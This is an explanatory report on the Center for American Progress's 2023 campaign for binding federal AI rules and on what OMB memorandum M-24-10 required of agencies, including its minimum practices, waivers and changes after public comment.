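# The Center for American Progress and the White House budget office's rules on federal agencies' use of AI

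## CAP's call for binding rules, October 2022 to October 2023

The Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive think tank in Washington, campaigned from April 2023 for binding rules on how US federal agencies use and buy artificial intelligence. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, issued such rules in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. The next administration replaced them in April 2025.

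Adam Conner, CAP's vice president for technology policy, and Megan Shahi, its director of technology policy, wrote the papers behind the campaign. Alondra Nelson, a distinguished senior fellow at CAP, had earlier been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and had led the development there of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to CAP's *CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*. CAP therefore knew the Blueprint well and had some stake in what became of it.

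### The Blueprint and the budget office

OSTP published the Blueprint in October 2022, after a year of consultation. It sets out five principles for automated systems:

- Systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- They should protect people from abusive data practices and give them a say over data about them.
- People should know when a system is in use and understand how it contributes to an outcome that affects them.
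- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human who can fix problems.

Each principle comes with recommended practices. Those for preventing discrimination include representative data, independent impact assessments, and tests for unequal outcomes before and after a system goes into use. The Blueprint states that it does "not constitute binding guidance for the public or Federal agencies".

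The government could give it force in several ways. Congress could pass a statute, which can bind companies as well as agencies and which only Congress can repeal. The president could sign an executive order, which directs the executive branch at once but which a later president can revoke. An OMB memorandum ranks below both. It is a numbered instruction from OMB's director to agency heads, and it usually carries out a statute or an order. It legally binds only agencies, though it may also affect contractors, as Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* points out about one of M-24-10's successors.

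CAP chose the executive order mostly because the president could act fastest. By Conner's account, Congress had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years. The weakness of an executive order is that it may not last. Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order*, which reported CAP's proposal the day it came out, added that lasting AI regulation would need Congress.

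### The April 2023 report

In *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Conner (2023) asked President Biden to immediately order every federal agency to apply the Blueprint to its own use of AI. Agencies would send plans to a new White House Council on AI within 90 days and implement them by 2024. Conner also called for an assessment, with a public summary, of every AI tool that agencies or contractors deploy. Assessors would use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released earlier that year. Conner's dozen recommendations also covered job losses, competition among AI companies and tracking the hardware used to train large models.

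Conner cited the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the White House, to support the NIST request. The committee's draft report recommended that the White House "encourage" agencies to implement the framework or something similar, whereas CAP's proposal would have required it.

OMB had a fairly small part in the plan. Conner asked for new OMB guidance to replace memorandum M-21-06 and to help implement the new order. M-21-06 was an odd choice because it did not cover agencies' own AI. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, told agencies how to approach the regulation of AI outside government and put government use "outside the scope". Conner also described the memorandum as following Executive Order 13960, the December 2020 order on agencies' own AI, but Vought had signed it about two weeks before that order. The error does not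 damage the proposal, but it does show that in April 2023 OMB had no memorandum on agency use for a new one to replace.

The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), Executive Order 13960, had already set principles for agencies' use of AI outside national security and defence. Because of the order, agencies were publishing inventories of their AI use cases, which Conner treated as a starting point. That July, CAP explained that it objected to the older texts because they barely mention equity or civil rights.

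### The procurement route and its legal limits

An order to agencies does not by itself bind their contractors, so Conner proposed that the president use the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The Act's stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of procurement, and the president may prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act.

In practice, the president first signs an order that sets a requirement and ties it to economy and efficiency. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which Congress created to coordinate procurement policy, then writes the requirement into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for purchasing. New procurement rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication for comment. Contracting officers then put the resulting clause into contracts as a term of sale, which companies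 must accept only if they choose to sell to the government.

The process can also move much faster. Biden ordered COVID-19 safeguards for contractors' workplaces on 9 September 2021, and a task force turned these into a vaccination requirement on 24 September. On 30 September, members of the council urged agencies to start using the new clause by 15 October, without waiting for the regulation to change.

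The courts also began to disagree about the Act over that vaccination requirement. The older and broader reading comes from a 1979 case, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*. President Carter had denied contracts above $5 million to companies that did not follow voluntary wage and price standards. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed this because it saw a "nexus" between the standards and likely savings to the government. In Midpage's copy of the opinion, the judges added that they were not writing the president "a blank check".

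In December 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld an injunction against the vaccination requirement for the three states that had sued (Engelhardt, 2022, *Louisiana v. Biden*). The Sixth Circuit followed in January 2023, holding that the Act does not authorise directives that simply "improve the efficiency of contractors and subcontractors" (*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden*, 2023, Justia). The Eleventh Circuit also took this narrow view, under which the Act covers only how the government itself contracts. *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (2024), in The Regulatory Review, sets out the main objection, that the narrow view would undercut the legal basis of many long-settled contractor rules. The Ninth Circuit sided with Biden on 19 April 2023, six days before CAP published its report (FindLaw).

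These decisions matter for CAP's proposal because Conner wanted contractors and subcontractors to assess "any AI tools they use or deploy". A rule about AI that the government is buying concerns the quality of the purchase, and could probably survive even the narrow reading. But a rule about the software a contractor uses to run its own business looks more like the vaccination requirement. The government would at least have had to show a link to savings or efficiency, and in several circuits that might not have been enough. Conner's report did not discuss this legal problem.

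The Act's scope is no clearer now. The Ninth Circuit read the Act narrowly in 2024, when it struck down an order setting a minimum wage for contractors' workers, while the Tenth Circuit read the Act broadly in a case about the same order. The Fifth Circuit upheld the minimum wage in February 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Fifth Circuit Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight Over Federal Contract Worker* (2025), but vacated that ruling as moot in March, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Biden*. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the Act's scope, as Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) points out. President Trump relied on the Act in March 2026 to restrict contractors' diversity programmes. The plaintiffs in a Maryland lawsuit argue that he exceeded his authority under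 it, according to Proskauer's *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors' "Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities" Challenged in Federal Lawsuit* (2026).

### Letters to the White House, July to September 2023

On 7 July, when OSTP was collecting comments for a national AI strategy, Shahi and Conner (2023) repeated CAP's requests for a binding Blueprint and for the use of the 1949 Act. They argued that the government could not wait for the strategy, because Microsoft had already announced access to OpenAI's models for government cloud customers. They also wanted federal guidance in place before generative AI became a default feature of government employees' office software. Shahi and Conner warned that any AI statute would need clear delegations of power to survive the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect explicit authorization from Congress for executive decisions of great consequence.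 They did not raise the doctrine in their recommendation on contractors, although the Fifth Circuit had used it against the vaccination requirement.

A revised version for the general public, *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner 2023), followed on 10 August. Its summary called for making the Blueprint "binding U.S. law", but its detailed recommendations were narrower. The executive order would cover the federal government's own use of AI, and Congress would separately write two of the Blueprint's principles into statute: safe and effective systems, and protection from algorithmic discrimination.

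The Center for American Progress (2023) wrote to Biden and Vice President Harris on 3 August with eight other organisations, including the NAACP, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The groups went further than the April report in several respects. They wanted the Blueprint itself to bind contractors and recipients of federal grants, whereas Conner had asked contractors only for NIST assessments. Agencies and contractors would have to stop using systems that did not comply. Law enforcement and national security would not be exempt. Agencies would still submit plans within 90 days, with full implementation a year after the order.

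The signatories also wanted the president to issue an order making the Blueprint binding, and OMB to then give agencies detailed instructions under that order. OMB guidance "alone is not sufficient", they wrote, and they did not consider compliance with the NIST framework a substitute either. The Center for American Progress (2023) and more than 60 other groups, including several labour unions, repeated these points in a shorter letter on 5 September, adding that merely including the Blueprint in OMB's guidance would not satisfy them.

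Business groups were divided over a binding Blueprint, according to Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce firmly opposed it. In the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023), Tom Quaadman argued that OSTP had consulted too few of those affected and had itself defined the Blueprint as a white paper, not government policy. OSTP had indeed defined it that way, but that was also why CAP wanted an order.

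### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 10.1, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, which set a deadline of 28 March 2024. The guidance had to require a Chief AI Officer in each agency and list uses that agencies should presume to affect rights or safety. It also had to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework:

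- consulting the public
- assessing data quality
- assessing and mitigating discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring systems after deployment
- offering human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions

The order gave CAP much of what it wanted, by a route the coalition had called inadequate. Biden told OMB to write binding practices for some uses of AI, based on parts of the Blueprint, rather than making the Blueprint itself binding. He left much of the detail to OMB. The order's list of practices included no general right to opt out and no data privacy practice; section 9 dealt with privacy separately. The interagency council that OMB was to chair would not cover AI in national security systems, an area the coalition had wanted the rules to cover.

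The difference is larger on contractors. Section 10.1 required OMB to develop, within 180 days of issuing the guidance, an "initial means" of aligning agencies' AI contracts with it. The provision cited the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and concerned AI that agencies acquire. It left out the part of CAP's proposal most open to legal challenge, Conner's idea of using the 1949 Act to make contractors assess the AI in their own operations.

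CAP seems to have been satisfied with the arrangement. Conner (2023) told OMB in December that its draft memorandum put the Blueprint's principles into effect for federal use of AI.

### What else was pushing OMB

OMB already owed Congress a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, so CAP should not be credited with its existence. The AI in Government Act of 2020, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), gave OMB 180 days from 27 December 2020 to publish a draft and 270 days, until September 2021, to issue the memorandum. Congress later specified, in the Advancing American AI Act, what OMB should consider when developing that guidance. OMB issued the memorandum, M-24-10, about two and a half years late. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* called it OMB's first government-wide policy on the risks of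 AI.

The White House had also promised guidance before most of CAP's campaign. On 4 May 2023, nine days after Conner's report, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) announced that OMB would publish draft rules that summer on how agencies develop, buy and use AI. Nine days is very little time to conceive and clear such a commitment, so work on it had probably begun before CAP published the report. The draft was late, and the coalition was still calling it "forthcoming" on 5 September.

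Other advocates wanted much the same thing. The Leadership Conference had organised its own letter in June, which CAP said more than 63 civil rights groups supported. In August the research and advocacy group Upturn, in its *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order*, asked OMB to require agencies to test algorithms for discrimination and look for less discriminatory alternatives. On 11 October, Democratic members of Congress wrote to Biden in support of a binding Blueprint. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2023), cited the 60-group appeal.

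The campaign more plausibly influenced how strong the rules were than whether they existed. The 2020 Act required OMB to "inform" agency policies, "recommend approaches" and identify "best practices" against discrimination. A purely advisory memorandum could have met those requirements. Mandatory practices drawn from the Blueprint went further, and were close to what CAP and its allies had spent six months requesting. Even so, their influence is hard to separate from the administration's own preferences. The Blueprint was a White House document, and the administration had already said in its May announcement that OMB's rules would centre on "safeguarding the American people's rights and safety".

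## What memorandum M-24-10 required of agencies

M-24-10 is OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a 34-page instruction that OMB's director, Shalanda Young, sent to agency heads on 28 March 2024. Agencies had to identify which of their AI uses significantly affected people's rights or safety. They then had to apply safeguards, called minimum practices, to each of those uses or stop using the AI. OMB explained many of its choices the same day in a response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

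### Legal basis and scope

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace OMB's instructions to write the memo to three sources: the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and Executive Order 14110. (Sorelle Friedler is not a neutral observer, having co-written the Blueprint at OSTP and contributed to M-24-10.)

OMB's authority to order agencies to stop using a system was less clear, and one commenter doubted it. In reply, OMB cited the 2020 Act and a clause of the 2022 Act that requires it to develop a way to address "any other issue or concern" relevant to appropriate use. OMB added that older statutes let it set binding policy on how agencies manage information technology.

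M-24-10 probably rests mostly on the older authority. A purely advisory memo could have satisfied the 2020 Act, and the clause OMB quoted from the 2022 Act comes from a subsection that is mostly about contracts and, according to the U.S. Code, expires in December 2027. Neither provision mentions making agencies stop using AI.

The memo applied to nearly the whole executive branch, including the independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 14110 had left out. It covered new and existing AI that agencies developed, bought or used, but not most research or agencies' regulation of other people's AI. OMB specified that no system was too simple to count as AI, but it excluded software that only follows human-written rules. Friedler and Selbst point out that this definition included standard statistical methods such as logistic regression, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses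 to score patients' care needs.

OMB made three exceptions for defence and intelligence:

- The memo did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, a category of information system that federal law defines. Some commenters feared that agencies would use this exclusion to shield law enforcement or immigration tools. OMB answered that the executive order required the exclusion and reserved such systems for a separate national security memorandum.
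- Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices even for AI outside national security systems, though OMB encouraged them to.
- The Department of Defense did have to follow the practices outside national security systems, but it did not have to list its AI uses individually.

The memo also did not cover state and local agencies, even when they ran programmes with federal money. The civil liberties group ACLU criticised OMB for this gap.

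### Which uses the minimum practices covered

OMB defined two categories, and a single use could fall into both. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, with the potential to significantly affect the safety of any of these:

- human life or well-being
- the climate or environment
- critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, including classified information

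AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity. The decision also had to have a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on at least one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, credit or employment
- access to critical government resources or services, such as healthcare or public housing

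The rules' coverage depended heavily on the phrase "principal basis", which OMB did not define. A system that denied an application by itself would clearly meet the test, but a score that an official weighed alongside several other documents might not. The voluntary Blueprint behind OMB's binding rules had a wider test, as Friedler and Selbst note, because it applied to systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people.

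OMB reduced the room for argument by listing purposes that it presumed to be safety-impacting or rights-impacting. Each list had 14 entries, many of them covering several uses. The safety list included:

- controlling the safety-critical functions of dams, electrical grids or nuclear reactors
- moving vehicles autonomously or semi-autonomously
- diagnosing patients or determining their treatment, which was also on the rights list
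- controlling access to government facilities

The rights list included:

- identifying criminal suspects, forecasting crime or reading licence plates to track cars over time
- assessing risks in immigration, asylum or detention cases
- screening job applicants, setting pay or recommending that an employee be disciplined
- deciding who is eligible for critical government services, or detecting fraud in them

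For the listed purposes, the AI only had to "control or significantly influence" the outcome. This standard is easier to meet than "principal basis", so the lists could cover a tool that fit neither definition.

A Chief AI Officer could exclude such a tool by documenting a determination that it did not meet the definitions. OMB required a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, and did not allow the officer to delegate the decision. The officer did not need OMB's approval, but had to report the determination to OMB within 30 days with supporting evidence and reassess it if the system or its use changed significantly.

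Agencies had to review every current or planned use of AI and follow the practices for any that met either definition, even if it was not on a list. But if an agency concluded that an unlisted use met neither definition, it did not have to send OMB a determination, so OMB would have found it harder to notice if the agency was wrong.

### Nine practices for both categories

Agencies had to complete three practices before using a safety-impacting or rights-impacting system:

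- **Impact assessment.** The agency documented the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data. If the agency could not get the data from a vendor, it had to get enough descriptive information to complete the assessment.
- **Real-world testing.** The agency tested the system in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. If it had no access to the underlying model, it could query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
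- **Independent evaluation.** A reviewer who had not directly taken part in developing the system checked the assessment and the test results.

The reviewer had to be independent of the system's developers but could be part of the same agency. OMB allowed the Chief AI Officer, an agency AI board or an existing testing office to conduct the review.

OMB borrowed directly from the Blueprint for its testing requirement. Friedler and Selbst compare the two passages and find several phrases that match almost word for word. The Blueprint also called for agencies to compare a system with the procedure already in place and to treat human performance as the minimum standard. OMB's passage sets no such minimum, but requires agencies to show that the system will achieve its expected benefits and that they have sufficiently mitigated its risks.

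The other six practices applied for as long as the agency used the system:

- monitoring it for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety
- reviewing its risks at least once a year and after significant modifications, with a new real-world test each time
- mitigating any new risks
- training its operators, including against automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and overlook contradictory information
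- identifying decisions that the AI could not make without additional human oversight, with a fail-safe where nobody could intervene in time
- publishing a plain-language description in the agency's use case inventory, and giving reasonable notice to people who dealt with a service that relied on the AI

OMB worded its rule against using risky AI more strongly for systems already in operation. Under the impact assessment requirement, agencies "should not" use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. Once a system was running, agencies "must stop" using it if its risks exceeded "an acceptable level" and could not be reduced enough. OMB did not define an acceptable level, so in practice each agency set its own.

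### Six more practices for rights-impacting AI

Rights-impacting systems had to meet six further requirements, two of them before use. The agency had to assess the system for discrimination by documenting any data about legally protected characteristics, such as race or age, and comparing the system's performance across demographic groups. The agency also had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity. If it could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for its decisions, subject to other applicable law.

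An agency also had to consult affected communities and take account of what they said. Public hearings, usability tests and customer surveys could count. For a fraud detection tool, the agency could consult a representative group instead of the people it was investigating. OMB explained that an agency should give up the AI only if, after considering negative feedback, it concluded that the AI would do more harm than good.

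The remaining four practices continued during use:

- **Monitoring for discrimination.** The agency had to look for discrimination that emerged after deployment and safely discontinue the AI if it could not mitigate the problem sufficiently.
- **Notice of adverse decisions.** The agency had to tell people when its use of AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. The notice had to explain how to contact the agency and, where a right of appeal existed, give information about it.
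- **Human review.** People who wanted to contest the AI's effect on them had to be able to reach a human who could consider the case and provide a remedy if appropriate.
- **Opt-out.** People had to have a convenient way to choose a human alternative.

The words "where practicable" qualified only human review and the opt-out. Agencies that could not offer an appeal had to create some other form of human oversight. The notice requirement had no such qualification, but notice had to be consistent with other law, and OMB accepted that immediate notice could be inappropriate during an active criminal investigation. As part of consultation, agencies had to seek feedback from the general public only "where appropriate".

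The opt-out was the weakest of the six. It did not apply to AI used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. A Chief AI Officer could also waive it by showing that the human alternative would be less fair, or that offering one would impose "undue hardship on the agency". The White House's *Administration announces completion of 150-day actions* gave airport security as its example of an opt-out, where travellers would still be able to decline facial recognition without losing their place in line.

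Most of the Blueprint's principles have a counterpart among these fifteen practices, but data privacy does not. Friedler and Selbst say, partly on anecdotal evidence, that new privacy rules were hard to justify internally because some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient. They add that a different part of OMB handled privacy.

### Stopping, extensions and waivers

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum practices, four months longer than OMB had proposed in its draft. After that, they had to stop using any noncompliant safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI until it complied. The memorandum made narrow exclusions for evaluating a product before buying it and for running the required tests under controlled conditions.

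An agency that needed more time could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a particular use. OMB wanted requests before 15 October 2024, with a justification, an account of how the agency was limiting the risks in the meantime, and a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew extensions.

A waiver excused a system from one or more of the practices. The Chief AI Officer could grant one on either of two grounds:

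- Following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall.
- Following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Waivers were potentially a larger loophole than extensions. Only OMB could grant an extension, for a year at most, whereas the agency's own officer could grant a waiver with no fixed end date. The agency did have to certify each year that the waiver was still valid. The second ground for a waiver also left a lot to the officer's judgement. The officer also had to promote AI within the agency and advocate its benefits to the public, which could make it harder to be strict. But the officer had to put the reasons for a waiver in writing, base them on a risk assessment of the specific system, and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

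### Reporting and enforcement

Every agency had to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days. Larger agencies also had to set up an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary or an equivalent official in the chair. Several other duties were meant to let OMB and the public see what agencies were doing:

- Within 180 days, and every two years until 2036, each agency had to publish a plan for complying with the memo or state that it did not use covered AI and did not expect to.
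- Each year, most agencies had to publish an inventory of their AI uses. Beginning in 2024, they had to identify the rights-impacting and safety-impacting ones and explain how they were managing the risks.
- Agencies had to publish totals for uses that they did not list individually, including those at the Department of Defense.
- Each year, agencies had to certify their determinations and waivers and publish a summary of each one with its justification, as far as law and policy allowed.

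The exceptions to public disclosure mattered most for policing, because agencies could withhold sensitive law enforcement information from their public documentation. The ACLU warned that such exceptions could undermine the memo. OMB would still receive reports on waivers and determinations, but outsiders would have less information to check those decisions.

OMB set no automatic financial penalty for agencies that failed to comply with the memo. Some commenters had wanted it to tie budget approvals and funding recommendations to compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways of overseeing agencies and did not think it "necessary or appropriate to precommit" to these consequences, particularly when the relevant statutes and executive orders did not specify them. It could presumably still raise an agency's failures during budget negotiations.

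Members of the public could not enforce the memo directly either. OMB stated in a footnote that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A person who did not receive a required notice would have needed another legal basis for a claim, such as constitutional due process or a discrimination statute. The memo did not displace those laws, and in some cases they may have required more of the agency than OMB did.

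This left enforcement largely to the agencies, with OMB overseeing them. Friedler and Selbst defend the approach, arguing that OMB's one technical office could not have supervised thousands of AI uses and that agencies know their own fields better. They accept the drawback that the rules work only as well as each administration's willingness to enforce them, helped by outside pressure.

### An illustration: summarising veterans' applications

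OMB explained that FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, could not also certify compliance with M-24-10. A security review can examine a product once for many agencies, but the risks that concerned OMB depended on what an agency did with the product. As an example, OMB compared a tool that summarises news articles with one that reviews applications for veterans' benefits.

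Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs had bought one summarisation tool and used it for both jobs. The press office's news summaries would not normally be a principal basis for a decision about anyone, and neither list mentions anything similar. The department would have included this use in its inventory, but none of the fifteen minimum practices would have applied to it.

The benefits use would have been different because deciding who is eligible for critical government services was on the rights list, so a tool that significantly influenced those decisions would have been presumptively rights-impacting. The Chief AI Officer might have tried to remove that presumption with a determination, arguing that staff read every application in full and used the summary only to navigate it. That argument would have been hard to defend if busy staff mostly relied on the summary, so the department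 would have needed to check how they actually worked.

Without a determination, the department would have started with the impact assessment. It might have set a target for faster decisions and listed the main danger, that a summary could leave out a crucial medical record. It could then have tested the tool on old applications, including badly scanned ones, and compared the summaries with the full files. An office outside the project would have reviewed the results. The department would also have checked whether the tool made more mistakes for some groups, such as older veterans or women, and consulted veterans' organisations and the staff who handle claims.

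Once the tool was in use, the department would have monitored it for errors and discrimination, fixed new problems, and repeated the real-world test at least annually and whenever the vendor significantly changed the model. Staff would have needed training not to trust a fluent summary over the documents. The department might also have decided that a human must read the whole file before any denial. Its inventory would have described the tool in plain language, and applicants would have received notice that it was in use.

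If the tool caused a veteran's claim to fail, the memo would have required the department to send the veteran a notice with contact details and information about any right to appeal. The department could have used its existing appeals process for the human review. It would also have had to let applicants ask to opt out of the tool and have a person handle their claim, where practicable and unless the Chief AI Officer had waived this requirement.

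If the department had not finished the independent evaluation by 1 December 2024, it would have had to stop using the tool on benefits claims unless it had an extension or a waiver. The press office could have kept using it. If the department had kept using the tool on claims anyway, a veteran denied benefits could have appealed in the ordinary way, but could not have relied on M-24-10 alone to make the department stop.

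## CAP's requests, OMB's answers and CAP's verdict, November 2023 to March 2024

OMB published its draft of M-24-10 on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the executive order. It received 208 submissions by the 5 December deadline, according to its response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). CAP sent two of them on the last day, its own comments and a joint letter it had written for 21 organisations, including itself.

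### What CAP and its allies asked for

In its own comments, the Center for American Progress (2023) called the draft "essential guidance". It found three of the Blueprint's five principles in the minimum practices: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination, and human alternatives. It thought the draft lacked the specifics agencies would need on the other two, notice and data privacy.

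CAP praised most warmly the definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI and the lists of presumed purposes. It also told OMB to ignore complaints that the requirements were too burdensome, because the requirements applied only where safety or rights were at stake. Most of its other comments were requests for changes. CAP's summary, *CAP Highlights Strengths and Needed Clarifications in Comments to OMB AI Guidance*, counts 13 specific concerns.

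The joint letter, also from the Center for American Progress (2023), was shorter and repeated most of these points. Its signatories included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, the American Association of People with Disabilities and three unions. On labour, the letter went further than CAP's own comments. It asked OMB to make agencies consult workers before deciding to use AI, and to give Chief AI Officers enough money and authority to do their jobs.

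In January 2024 CAP and eight other groups, including the ACLU, the Brennan Center for Justice and Upturn, combined their requests in a five-page list, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation*. The list shows which groups had made each request. Some requests went beyond anything CAP had proposed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted OMB to ban certain uses of AI, including emotion recognition, and the Brennan Center wanted an outside oversight body modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

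Other commenters wanted narrower or simpler rules. OMB did not name them, but several of their requests would have suited companies that sell AI to the government:

- **An exhaustive list of covered uses**, or risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB replied that no list could cover every federal use, and that its own approach was simpler than tiers.
- **Less documentation of training data.** Some commenters said that full documentation was infeasible for very large datasets and could expose trade secrets. OMB accepted summaries where an agency could not get the data itself, but kept questions about vendors' data because flawed training data affects how a system performs.
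- **More time to apply the minimum practices**, which OMB granted.

### How the text changed

The table compares CAP's main requests with the draft and the final memo.

| CAP's request | Draft, November 2023 | Final memo, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people in real time that they are dealing with AI | The inventory entry serves as notice, with a link where practicable | Agencies must also give "reasonable and timely notice" to people who use the service and are likely to be affected |
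| Require data minimisation and limits on retention | No requirement | No requirement |
| Publish determinations and waivers | Agencies report them to OMB | Agencies also publish a summary and justification of each, as far as law and policy allow |
| Let the deputy secretary revisit the Chief AI Officer's decisions | No such review | No such review |
| Create a process, open to the public, for adding presumed purposes | No process, but agencies may add their own lists | No process |
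| Stop using AI that fails any part of the impact assessment or the independent evaluation | Explicit only if benefits do not outweigh risks | Explicit only if benefits do not outweigh risks |
| Add disability to the definitions and the lists | In neither | Two narrow mentions in the rights list |
| Add union activity to the rights list | Not listed | Not listed |
| Issue guidance before agencies switch on generative AI in office software they already have | No requirement | No requirement |
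| Cover federal grants | Not covered | Not covered |
| Make agencies list their powers to regulate AI | No requirement | No requirement |

CAP got most of what it wanted on notice and publication, and rather little elsewhere. Even where the final text matches a request, CAP may not have caused the change. For example, eight of the nine groups behind the January list had asked for tighter rules on waivers. OMB also answered commenters by topic rather than individually.

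### Notice and data privacy

CAP objected that the draft treated an inventory entry as adequate public notice. People would have had to know that the inventory existed and then search it, and many agencies published theirs as one large PDF or spreadsheet. CAP wanted a notice at the point of use, with any link leading to the entry for that system. The final memo came close to this and also required a direct way to reach any public documentation.

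CAP also wanted people to learn how and why a system had contributed to a decision, as the Blueprint recommends. OMB only told agencies to meet any existing duty to explain. It argued that government decisions vary too much for a "one-size-fits-all notice requirement", and that other laws may require more.

OMB strengthened the separate requirement to notify people of adverse decisions by removing the words "where practicable". But it also changed when the requirement applied. The draft would have required notice whenever AI "meaningfully influences" a decision about someone, while the final text required it when use of the AI "results in" an adverse decision. Under the final wording, an agency could more easily argue that a minor contribution from AI did not trigger the requirement.

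On privacy, CAP suggested that agencies collect only strictly necessary data, limit how long they keep it, and adopt standards like those in the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from 2022. OMB added none of this and gave no reason in its response to comments. It did state in the memo that general privacy policies remained in place, which fits Friedler and Selbst's account of officials who thought existing privacy law was enough.

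Data minimisation did come up in connection with testing for discrimination. Some commenters worried that the tests would push agencies to collect more demographic data, so OMB focused them on data that agencies could readily access. This protects privacy but makes discrimination harder to detect when an agency has no demographic data.

### Determinations, waivers and a narrower definition

CAP warned that the Chief AI Officer's power to decide that a listed use did not meet the definitions could exempt "vast swathes of AI". It found such a case "a confusing one to imagine". It had similar concerns about waivers, and asked OMB to set a high bar for them, publish a master list, and let the deputy secretary revisit both kinds of decision.

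OMB chose transparency over tighter control when it added duties to publish both kinds of decision and recertify them every year. In the draft, a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, unless circumstances changed significantly or the officer revoked it. OMB did not adopt other commenters' proposals to time-limit or abolish waivers, and it did not respond specifically to the idea of review by a more senior official. The deputy secretary chaired the AI governance board in larger agencies and could presumably have raised a bad decision there, but the memo gave nobody a right to such a review.

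At the same time, OMB narrowed the definitions that CAP had praised. In the draft, AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a basis" for a decision with a significant effect. The final version required the output to be "a principal basis". The change was larger for safety-impacting AI, because the draft had covered any AI with the potential to "meaningfully impact" safety, however little a decision relied on its output.

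Suppose the Department of Agriculture used a model to score farmers' loan applications, and a loan officer read the score alongside the farm's accounts, a valuation of the land and notes from a visit. The tool would have been rights-impacting under the draft, because the score was clearly a basis for the decision. Under the final wording, the department could argue that it wasn't, because the score was only one of four considerations and not the principal one.

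The lists would not have fully solved this problem. Allocating loans was a presumed purpose, so the minimum practices would have applied at first if the score significantly influenced decisions. But the Chief AI Officer could then have determined that the tool did not meet the definition. After that, a farmer who narrowly missed a loan because of a low score would have had no right under the memo to be told about the AI, though lending law might still have required some explanation.

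OMB therefore made determinations more visible but also easier to justify. CAP was right that it was hard to think of a listed use that would fail the draft's definition. The phrase "principal basis" gave agencies a fairly obvious argument that a use did fail it. Some commenters had complained that the definitions could catch harmless uses, and OMB said it had adjusted the language "to clarify the intended scope", but it did not explain the word "principal".

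OMB also changed the wording from effects on an "individual's or community's" rights to effects on a "specific individual or entity". The new wording could exclude a tool that ranks neighbourhoods for a new service, even if it consistently puts poor areas last, because the decision is not about any particular person.

Each list grew from 11 entries to 14. OMB added uses such as identifying people by their biometrics in public places and copying someone's voice without consent. It removed responses to insider threats. When it considered a new entry, it asked whether federal agencies were likely to use AI that way, whether the use was specific enough for safeguards to work, and whether the lists already covered it.

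CAP wanted the new council of Chief AI Officers to keep adding to the lists, with suggestions from the public. OMB replied that it could already update its memoranda and that the underlying statutes required periodic updates. It moved the lists to an appendix to make them easier to revise. The draft had encouraged agencies to define additional presumed purposes, but the main text of the final memo did not.

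### When agencies should not use AI

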